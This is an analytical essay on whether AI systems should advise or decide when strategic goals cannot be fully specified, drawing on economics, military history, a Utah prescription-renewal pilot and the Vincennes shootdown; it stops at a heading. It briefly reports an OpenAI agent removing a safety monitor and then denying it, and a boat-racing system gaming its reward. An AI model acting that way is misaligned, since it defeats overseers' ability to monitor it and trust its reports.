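# Advising or deciding: how much authority to give AI when strategic goals cannot be fully specified

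## What it means for a machine to advise or to decide

Governments, armies, banks and hospitals use software to help them decide what to do. Much of it is advisory. This decision-support software gathers data and offers assessments, recommendations or ranked options, and nothing happens until a person chooses. Other systems have delegated authority, so their choices take effect without anyone approving each case. The two arrangements differ in who holds decision authority, the right to choose an action and have it carried out. Organisations find this authority hardest to allocate when the goal is strategic, such as winning a war on acceptable terms or keeping a financial system stable, because nobody can write down in advance everything the goal involves.

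### One prescription, handled three ways

In Utah, a patient who is running out of blood pressure tablets can ask an AI system to renew the prescription, under a pilot that the state agreed with the health technology company Doctronic. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the first phase, so the system only advises at that stage.

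Suppose instead that the machine sent the renewal to the pharmacy after an hour unless a physician stopped it. A physician busy with other patients would then let the renewal through by doing nothing. Utah's pilot has no stage exactly like this. The closest thing is that pharmacists may refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

After the first phase, the system is to renew prescriptions for the next 1,000 patients before physicians review them. It is then to renew prescriptions alone, with a check on 10% of interactions (Fortune, 2026). Accounts differ on whether the first phase ends after 250 patients or after 250 renewals in each category of drug. Doctronic was still in that phase after it published its early results in May 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI that were also part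 of the state's experiment by October.

Engineers have a standard scale for comparing such arrangements. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the wording most later writers cite, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The prescription cases' positions in the table are approximate.

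| Level | What the computer does | The prescription |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The physician handles the request alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Utah's first phase |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The renewal that goes out after an hour |
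| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Review of every renewal afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Review of a 10% sample |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

At levels 2 to 5, a person is "in the loop" because the action waits for a human choice. At level 6, the person is "on the loop": they watch a process that runs by itself and step in if something looks wrong. Level 7 is also "on the loop" if the person can still stop or reverse the action. Level 6 already counts as delegated authority, since the machine's choice takes effect unless the person objects.

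The scale describes a whole decision with one number, although deciding involves several kinds of work. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Sheridan, later corrected this by separating four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can do nearly all of the first two and leave the choice to a person. Military decision-support systems work this way, but they also do some of the work of choosing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that assemble a picture of the situation from scattered data and then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. The commander still chooses, but relies on a picture and a list of options prepared by other people or software.

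### Who signs and who determines the outcome

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority comes from law, rank or contract, while real authority depends mostly on who has the information.

Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects. Each spends effort to learn what the projects are worth, and the principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent's proposal therefore determines the outcome when the agent is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.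 If a physician had time to look properly into one request in ten, and the software could make an informed proposal in nine cases out of ten, the software would determine 81% of outcomes, even though the physician signed every decision.

How hard will the principal look? Let *B* be her gain from her preferred project, and let α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, be the share of that gain she can expect from the agent's favourite. She keeps investigating until the cost of a little more checking, *g*′(*E*), equals the benefit:

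(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*)

The left side shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed (*e* rises) or its aims move closer to the principal's (α rises). Checking then becomes less worthwhile, and real authority moves to the adviser with no change in the rules. Overload has a similar effect because it makes each check more burdensome, and so does urgency because it leaves no time to check. An example from the paper is the outside member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the document is finished and can then do little except accept it.

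The agents in the model are people, so only some of its reasoning applies to software. A large part of the case for delegating is that employees put in more effort when the boss cannot overrule them. This does not apply to software, so an organisation that delegates to it must gain in other ways, chiefly through speed and saved staff time. Other parts of the model transfer more easily. Under contingent delegation, the agent acts without prior approval and the principal may reverse the choice afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the loss from letting the choice stand is larger than that cost. For example, cancelling a prescription renewal takes only a telephone call if the patient has not yet taken the tablets.

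Formal authority also keeps some value for a principal who knows little, because she can use it to get information. If one of the possible projects would do her real harm, she can refuse to sign until the agent supplies evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This works only if she can check the evidence and has time to insist on it.

Whoever drafts the options can also steer the choice. In the memoir extract in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that departments asked to offer the president a choice commonly put their preferred policy between two absurd ones. A president who knew nothing could satisfy every department by always picking the second of three options. Nixon disliked receiving a single recommendation that he could only accept or reject, so his White House asked each agency for options. Kissinger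 and his staff then screened those options, as The Harvard Crimson recounted, and gained much of the control over which ones reached the president.

Sometimes the person with the authority to decide is given no option they would want. In the early 1970s the US plan for nuclear war offered five attack options, and the smallest used 2,500 warheads, according to the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Nixon and Kissinger had heard a briefing on the plan within days of taking office in 1969. According to the National Security Archive, they found the options unbelievable and unusable in a regional crisis. Nixon had full legal authority over nuclear weapons, but in a crisis he would have had to choose one of these attacks, improvise or do nothing.

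Software that drafts options can come to hold the same kind of power. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal right to sign. Park adds that the vendor's training of the system limits how far a customer can change its recommendations by rewording the request. Suppose a model favours one option 90% of the time under neutral wording. Its behaviour must shift by at least 0.51, on Park's measure of distance between probability distributions, before it favours the other option. If it starts at 99%, the minimum is 1.61. If the vendor's training doesn't allow a shift that large, no prompt will make the model favour the other option, and the customer may never learn that a differently trained model would have favoured it.

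### Why strategic goals stay incomplete

None of this would matter much if the organisation could state exactly what it wanted and check each proposal against that. For some tasks it can. At MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could program an undersea manipulator arm to unscrew a nut and drop it in a box. The arm turned the nut and pulled. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm turned it again. That test captured the whole objective of unscrewing the nut.

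A government that wants to deter an attack without starting a war has no comparable test because the parts of its goal conflict, as American nuclear policy in the 1970s shows. In 1974 Kissinger worried that many of the new, smaller attack options were too timid. According to a Pentagon memorandum quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option?*, he thought a mild strike would probably convince the enemy to persevere, to answer in kind, or both. But a strike heavy enough to impress Moscow could look like the start of an all-out attack and bring on the war the policy was meant to prevent.

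People also disagreed about how much weight each part deserved. Schlesinger (1974) called for options "other than suicide or surrender" in *Strategic Forces*, his annual report as Secretary of Defense. Critics replied that such options made nuclear war dangerously thinkable. The dispute was partly about facts, such as whether limited options would make a war more likely, and partly about how much risk of a small nuclear war a country should accept to reduce the risk of a general one. More data would not have settled the second question. In a democracy, that question is for elected leaders to decide, and their successors may decide it differently.

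Events also changed the content of the goal. Washington had relied on the threat to destroy the Soviet Union if attacked, and Schlesinger argued that the growth of the Soviet missile force had undercut that threat. The aim was still to deter, but a specification written ten years earlier would have produced the wrong forces. The goal can change much faster once fighting starts. Kissinger liked to quote Bismarck's warning to statesmen whose reasons for entering a war look less plausible at its end than at its beginning.

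Governments deliberately leave parts of their strategic goals vague. Official US policy was to end a general nuclear war "under terms favorable to the United States", without committing to any particular terms. Vague wording lets officials who disagree sign the same document. It also helps deterrence, because a government that published the exact point at which it would fight would show its opponent how far it could safely go. A complete specification could damage the objective it described if it leaked.

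A machine can be given only a measured goal, the part of the objective that it can score. For a nuclear planner, this might be the number of missile silos an attack would destroy, which leaves out whether the Soviet leadership would then stop. Contracts between people have the same problem. Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody can describe the projects in advance, so the contract in their model settles only who will choose among them. Park notes that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and to write into a contract, so organisations rely on rules about what nobody may do and who must review the exceptions. When instructions cannot be complete, much of what they would have settled depends on who is chosen to fill the gaps. One proposal is to let machines handle prediction, meaning estimates of facts and outcomes, while people judge what those outcomes are worth.

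### Relying too much and too little

Keeping a person in the loop protects the unwritten part of a goal only if that person uses the machine's advice well. One obstacle is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a physician might sign a renewal even though the patient's record, open on the same screen, shows a reason to refuse. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. A physician might miss a dangerous combination of drugs because the software did not flag it. Automation bias can occur even when the software is not advanced. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence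 against it, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. A physician would show it by overriding sound renewals because the system had once made a conspicuous mistake. Training people to distrust machines in general can therefore replace one error with the other.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model because both give the adviser real authority. Automation bias is an error, whereas the principal in the model accepts the proposal because that is her best choice given how little she knows. Training and better screen design may reduce a bias, but they do little for a physician with two minutes per request, who needs more time or fewer requests.

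Both definitions also depend on a standard of accuracy. A prescription renewal has one, at least in principle, because the drug was either safe for that patient or not. A recommendation to threaten an opponent rests partly on predictions that events may later confirm or refute, and partly on a view of which risks are worth running. That view cannot be scored for accuracy, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether a minister who accepted the advice relied on the machine too much.

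## The argument that machines should predict and people should judge

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, developed a well-known military version of the proposal to let machines predict and people judge. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that armies that rely more on AI will depend more on people. AI makes predictions easier to produce, but they are of little use without good data and clear judgment, and armies at war tend to be short of both.

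### A decision in four parts

Goldfarb and Lindsay's earlier essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) sets out the steps of the argument most plainly. A decision needs data about the world, a prediction that fills in what the data leave out, a judgment about which outcomes are worth having, and an action. Officers know this cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and armies have automated it one part at a time. Engines and long-range weapons extended what soldiers could do, digital sensors and networks took over much of the observing, and machine learning now does a growing share of the predicting. Prediction here includes recognition as well as forecasting, so software that recognises a vehicle in a photograph is predicting a missing label.

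Judgment is a separate task from prediction. Lindsay's later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) illustrates this with an umbrella. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they dislike carrying one.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) formalizes the distinction. A decision maker chooses an action *x*, whose payoff *u*(*x*, θ) depends on an uncertain state of the world, θ. Prediction improves the estimate of θ. Judgment is the work of finding out *u*, which takes effort in this model but which standard decision theory treats as already known. The paper gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose the software puts the chance of fraud at 10%, and a fraudulent payment would cost the bank $100. If refusing an honest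 customer costs $5 in goodwill, approval has an expected cost of $10 and refusal $4.50, so the bank should refuse. If the goodwill is worth $20, refusal has an expected cost of $18, so the bank should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 10%.

The next step is that prediction and judgment are economic complements, like bread and butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. When AI makes predictions cheaper, organisations make more of them, and each one needs somebody to judge what the possible outcomes are worth. If people can state that judgment in advance as a rule of the form "if X then Y", a machine can apply it to any number of cases. If they can't, someone has to judge case by case. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of high blood pressure, because its treatment varies so much between patients.

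In war, the payoff function corresponds to the mission's objectives and its limits, such as the rules of engagement. People rarely agree on these. Parts of a military disagree about strategy, political factions disagree about war aims and terms for negotiation, and allies have their own priorities. The enemy also has reasons to make judgment harder. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an opponent facing good automated targeting to present more morally difficult targets and to try to divide alliances and societies.

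They therefore sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment. Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, which suits automation. Strategy and command usually have neither, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so the machine should support a person. Automation is riskiest when the goal is clear and the data are poor, because the system will pursue its goal against the wrong targets.

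*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* reaches a similar conclusion using eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed for tasks suited to machine learning. One is clear feedback on definable goals, but goals in war are ambiguous and disputed, and military organisations tend to measure their own performance instead. Another is that the task should not change quickly, which conflicts with the hope that AI will speed up war. War comes closest to meeting the condition that some error is tolerable, though commanders tolerate far less error in nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

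In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, easier prediction makes judgment more valuable only as long as judgment isn't too difficult. A forecast is useful only if it can change the choice. A decision maker who cannot tell what a risky action would be worth in any state of the world will take the safe option whatever the forecast. Likewise, a cabinet that cannot agree on what it would accept to end a war gains little from a better estimate of enemy losses. For the hardest strategic decisions, easier prediction may mostly produce forecasts that nobody can use, or tempt officials to substitute whatever the forecasts measure for the goal they failed to agree on.

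The argument also implies that more human judgment will be needed, but reserving judgment for people works only if enough capable people have time to exercise it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect junior personnel to make more value judgments in politically delicate places, and they warn against underestimating the skills this will take. They add that spreading responsibility so widely may leave no one responsible.

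### Who fills the gaps in an instruction

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on contract law and economics to compare an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, with an employment contract. Neither can cover everything, because drafters cannot imagine every situation, drafting costs money, and some things that matter are impossible to describe or verify. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it learned to score well by circling the targets and never finished the race.

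Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they know they will have better information later, and they plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. This supports the case for giving AI an advisory role. If a government cannot yet know what a reasonable ceasefire would look like, it may do better to leave the question open and choose who will answer it than to write down a poor answer now.

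Where a contract does not specify what to do, economists recommend giving authority to the party whose unwritten choices matter most to the joint result. When that party is the agent, the simplest solution is to sell him the firm, so that he bears all the consequences of his choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the true human utility function, but nobody can write that function for a strategic goal. As a partial substitute, they suggest scoring the system on more of its effects. A system that labels photographs for a social network, for example, could also be scored on advertising revenue or bad publicity. Adding measures helps, but it still leaves the goal incompletely specified.

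They also draw a warning from research on incentives by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore produce better teaching. Similarly, a planning system scored on the number of valid targets it finds will get better at finding them, but nobody scores whether striking them helps to end the war. Improving the system on its measured goal can harm the rest of the objective.

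### When the person stops looking

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to study whether a person given authority will use it. A principal gives the final decision either to an employee or to an AI. With probability *E*, the AI learns what the available projects are worth, without effort. The employee learns this with probability *e*, which he can raise by working harder. Whichever lacks authority reports to the other. An informed employee with authority picks his own favourite project, which gives the principal a share α of what her favourite would give her. An informed AI picks the principal's favourite.

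Let *b* be what the employee gains from his favourite project, β the share of that gain he gets from the principal's favourite, and *g*′(*e*) the cost of a little more effort. He stops working harder when:

- (1 − β*E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), if he has authority
- (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*e*), if the AI has it

Because β is at most 1, he works at least as hard when he makes the decision. But his effort falls in both cases as the AI improves. The table applies these equations to invented values: the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to her, α is 0.8, β is 0.5, *b* is 1 and effort *e* lowers his payoff by *e*²/2. With these values, an employee without an AI always finds the answer.

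| AI's chance of learning the payoffs | Employee's chance, if he decides | Principal's payoff | Employee's chance, if the AI decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 80.0 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 72.5 | 0.70 | 69.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 76.5 | 0.30 | 77.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 84.5 | 0.10 | 90.8 |

A mediocre AI leaves the principal worse off than no AI, even though the employee keeps the final decision, because the employee cuts his effort by more than the AI can make up for. At 0.7 the AI should hold the authority, but the principal is still worse off than without it. Athey and colleagues describe the risk that people "fall asleep at the wheel". They conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could build, or even one biased against the employee's interests, so that he works to stop the AI's choice from prevailing.

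This model is not enough to settle who should decide about a war, because it assumes that an informed AI picks what the principal wants, which is the point in dispute when the objective is incompletely specified. The result about effort depends much less on that assumption, so a government that adds a person to the process cannot treat that person's attention as fixed.

### What a reviewer has to catch

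The following calculation illustrates how much a reviewer must catch to justify the delay that review causes. The numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose the machine's pick harms the unmeasured part of the objective with probability *m*, at a cost *L*. A reviewer catches a share *q* of the harmful picks. The review delays every case at a cost *d*, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share *r* of the good picks, at a cost *g* each. The average cost per case is then:

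- Delegation: *mL*
- Advice: *d* + *m*(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *m*)*rg*

Advice does less harm when *mqL* is greater than *d* + (1 − *m*)*rg*, that is, when the reviewer prevents more harm than delay and mistaken rejections cause. The table uses *m* = 0.02, *d* = 5, *r* = 0.1 and *g* = 10.

| Review | *q* | *L* | Cost of delegation | Cost of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 1,000 | 20 | 9.98 |
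| Hurried | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 21.98 |
| Hurried, with more at stake | 0.2 | 10,000 | 200 | 165.98 |

The reviewer must catch about 30% of the harmful picks to justify the delay when *L* is 1,000, but only 3% when *L* is 10,000. An organisation can therefore have good reason to keep a weak review, but it would be wrong to call it an effective safeguard when, as in the last row, four-fifths of the harm still gets through.

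The catch rate is unlikely to stay constant. Slides by Gans in the Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) consider a person whose judgment gets worse as they monitor more environments. Past some point, the machine has real authority. Commanders who use AI to handle more cases with the same staff lower *q*. Delay can also reverse the result. Even with careful review, delegation becomes the better choice once *d* exceeds about 15.

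*L* is the hardest number to estimate. For a prescription renewal, doctors can estimate it from past cases. For a war that must end on acceptable terms, *L* is how bad it would be to damage something nobody has fully described. Two ministers might agree on every forecast, yet one might put *L* at 300 and the other at 10,000 because the second cares more about an ally's trust. If review is hurried, only the minister who chose 300 should delegate.

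Averaging their views doesn't help much. Suppose officials give the low figure a 90% chance of being right and the high figure 10%. The average is 1,270, and hurried review is not quite worthwhile. At 85% and 15%, the average is 1,755, and the review is worthwhile. Who should decide then depends on a difference of five percentage points that no record could confirm. The error rate *m* is also uncertain, because harm to an aim that nobody measures doesn't appear in any log.

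The calculation also leaves out a benefit of review. A machine with a mistaken assumption will repeat the mistake in every similar case, so a reviewer who catches it once may prevent many later errors, if the organisation lets them report it and stop the system.

### Ranking options already requires a goal

A system that only recommends still has to choose what to recommend. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action for commanders. Suppose such a system predicts that one plan would take a bridge in two days with 40 civilian deaths, and another would take it in six days with five. Ranking the faster plan first means treating the four days saved as worth at least 35 civilian lives. If the commander never specified that tradeoff, it came from the software's designers or its training.

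Designers can meet part of this objection by having the system list each plan's predicted days and deaths without ranking the plans, so that the commander weighs them herself. But the software still picks the shortlist, which gives it the kind of control that Kissinger's staff had over Nixon's options. The commander can ask for a slower plan with fewer deaths only if she suspects that one exists.

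So a machine that only advises still takes part in judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay partly concede this. They describe military planning as a mixture of prediction and judgment, and they expect people to put a lot of effort into guiding and auditing the system. Advice still differs importantly from delegation because the commander can notice the 40 deaths before they happen, though whether she does depends on the catch rate.

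### Armies delegate without complete instructions

Armies have long given wide authority to people whose goals they could not fully specify. Under mission command, a commander tells a unit what to achieve and why (the "commander's intent") and lets the officer on the spot decide how. A captain ordered to hold a bridge may learn that the enemy is crossing at a ford upstream. Because she knows the order was meant to stop the enemy from crossing, she moves her company to the ford. Why couldn't a machine also be given authority to act on incomplete instructions?

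Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield answer with the example of a robot that moves boxes across a room. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so when someone puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also doesn't mention the vase walks around it, because law and custom add implied terms to the contract, and she expects to pay for the damage or lose her reputation if she breaks it. No simple rule can replace those terms. "Disturb nothing" fails if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, but it may be the right rule if the patients regard the vase as sacred. The captain's orders also have implied terms, which come from her training, the laws of war and the prospect of a court martial.

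This reply was stronger in 2018 than it is now. A current language model has been trained on enough writing about human life to infer that people mind broken vases. Liability is harder to transfer to a machine, because it cannot lose its rank or stand trial, so any punishment falls on someone else. Familiarity also matters, because a commander who has trained with a captain for two years can guess how she will fill a gap in her orders. An army has less such experience with a new model, and an update may make some of it outdated.

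Mission command has a mixed record. Goldfarb and Lindsay mention targeting errors and prisoner abuse by American personnel in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also operates within rules of engagement that reserve some decisions for higher levels. The doctrine therefore shows that an incomplete goal does not always rule out delegation, and it suggests a better test, which is whether the commander can foresee how the delegate will act and can correct the result. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, moves in this direction by arguing that armies should look beyond a model's reliability to how well people and machines think together under uncertainty.

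### Settling priorities before the emergency

A tired officer with two minutes and incomplete information may be the worst person to decide how much risk to civilians a military aim can justify. Ministers, lawyers and commanders could settle the question months earlier, with time to argue, and have engineers write the answer into the software. The machine would then apply it the same way every time. Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for this, since they hold that judgment people can specify in advance leads naturally to automation and strengthens control from the top. The cost model also supports this approach when haste cuts the catch rate to 0.2.

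The outcome then depends on whether the designers foresaw the case. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on battle-management computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US programme to shoot down ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his objection that engineers had to base fire-control software on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, which the enemy might change on the day of battle. Military software usually became reliable through repairs in the field, and the armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter to make these repairs. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

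Parnas also dismissed the idea that AI could help with the problem, and much of that pessimism has proved wrong as AI has improved. His point about requirements still holds, because it never depended on how good the software was. If nobody can state what a system is supposed to do, a proof that the program is correct doesn't establish much. An opponent can also exploit a fixed rule. If a system never fires near hospitals, the opponent will put launchers beside them, and somebody will have to decide whether to keep the rule.

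The objection holds for prohibitions and for situations that recur often enough to study. It is much weaker for new situations, where a hurried officer's judgment isn't the only alternative to deciding in advance. A headquarters can revise its priorities every day of a campaign, and a system can refer unusual cases upwards when there is time. When decisions are made in advance, it also matters who makes them. A contractor's engineer who picks a threshold because the software requires one is judging how much harm is acceptable, perhaps without any minister knowing that this judgment had to be made.

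### Predicting what somebody wants

Agrawal and colleagues based their division of labour on a premise they stated in 2019, that AI had no way to work out a person's utility function, apart from rudimentary experiments in closed environments. This premise has held up poorly. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, and added guidance on using past chats and memories as context. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. If software can predict what a commander would judge best, judgment starts to look like a kind of prediction. Lindsay had raised this possibility when Georgia Tech reported on the 2022 article,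 asking when armies would automate judgment and whether some parts of it would be hard to automate.

In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI accepts that literal obedience fails in cases the user didn't foresee, but warns that a model which "privately decides" what a person really wants undermines human agency. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model may point that out and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* draws a similar line for society: benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should not pursue that goal autonomously, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone.

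These are statements of what OpenAI wants. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Better models would resolve that complaint and, for many tasks, the whole objection. The captain's commander had a settled purpose, which a good enough model could infer from the order to hold the bridge. But a cabinet split over what to concede for a ceasefire has no such purpose until its members form one by arguing, bargaining and voting, and some will change their minds on the way. Even if a model could forecast the vote correctly 19 times out of 20, the forecast would not bind the ministers who lost or give the other side's negotiators anything to rely on.

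The case for keeping such decisions with people therefore depends less than it did in 2019 on what machines cannot work out, and more on who is entitled to commit a country and who can be held accountable for it. A prime minister could still usefully consult the forecast before the meeting. But if her office let the forecast replace the vote, she would have delegated the decision, even if the cabinet would have chosen the same thing.

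## Air defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

A ship's crew with a missile coming at them has no time to argue and vote like a cabinet. The Silkworm missiles that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in the 1980s could cross the water in seconds. The crew may not seem to need a debate either, because their goal of destroying whatever is about to hit the ship looks narrow enough to write down. If delegated authority makes sense anywhere in war, it should make sense here, and the US Army and Navy have for decades had air defence systems that can fire without a human command.

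### How the systems sort what they detect

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot both use radar to follow objects in the air and guide missiles to intercept them. Each object becomes a "track" with a position, course, speed and altitude. The crew or the software labels the track, for example as friend, unknown or hostile. They base the label on the object's movements, any radar signals it gives off and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a working transponder answers automatically.

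Identification friend or foe (IFF) replies come in several modes. Mode II is military and Mode IV is encrypted. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can send it too. Getting no reply is also ambiguous, because the object could be a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Both systems let commanders choose how much of the work to automate. The table simplifies a comparison by Kahn and colleagues.

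| Who labels the track | Who decides to fire | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Crew | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software | Crew | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Software, which also picks out threats | Crew | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Software | Software, unless a person halts it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

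In the first three rows, the system has at most an advisory role. In the last, it has delegated authority.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

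The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from a joint civil and military airport at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. One of the ship's guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. An operator entered the Airbus as a new track, "unknown, assumed enemy".

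At about 10:20 the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He had pointed his IFF equipment at the airliner as it left the airport, but the equipment did not follow moving targets automatically, so it kept sending queries to the area around the runway for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far.

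From then on, most of the crew believed they were tracking a fighter. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not respond to repeated radio warnings. Its pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency.

In the last minute or so, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing and his console displayed its altitude. The captain's air warfare adviser had the same information on his console but passed on the report without checking. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who reported to him. The table compares the recorded data at launch with what the crew reported afterwards.

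| | Ship's recorded data | Crew's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 13,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF code | Mode III only | Mode II, matching an F-14 |

The crew's figure of 7,800 feet probably had some basis, since the aircraft did pass through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The public also heard a mistaken account when Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

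*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as one of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry supports only part of this. Crowe wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Aegis gave the crew correct measurements but no identification that they could reject. The adviser trusted his colleagues and did not look at his screen, but he did not distrust Aegis.

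The display made that mistake easier. Rogers mostly watched a large screen that could not show altitude in real time, and he kept the screen focused on the gunboats. He had less than a minute to make the final decision. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software. The missing altitude and the IFF equipment that stayed pointed at the runway fit that explanation well. It explains the adviser's error less well, because the adviser's own console showed the correct altitude.

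The two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the report was decisive, because a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still have attacked and Rogers had almost no time left. On the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, the captain saw the track at about 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, though his decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying straight at his ship.

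Rogers held formal authority, but much of the real authority had passed to a petty officer shouting into a crowded voice circuit. The admiral who approved the engagement from Bahrain had no live data link and could not check the ship's reports. Rogers did exercise judgment when he refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because no radar signals confirmed that the aircraft was an F-14. But when he finally fired, he was judging the danger to his ship from false information.

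Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. An automatic setting would have used the correct altitude, but it could still have fired on the airliner if its rules treated as hostile any unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings.

### The Patriot in Iraq

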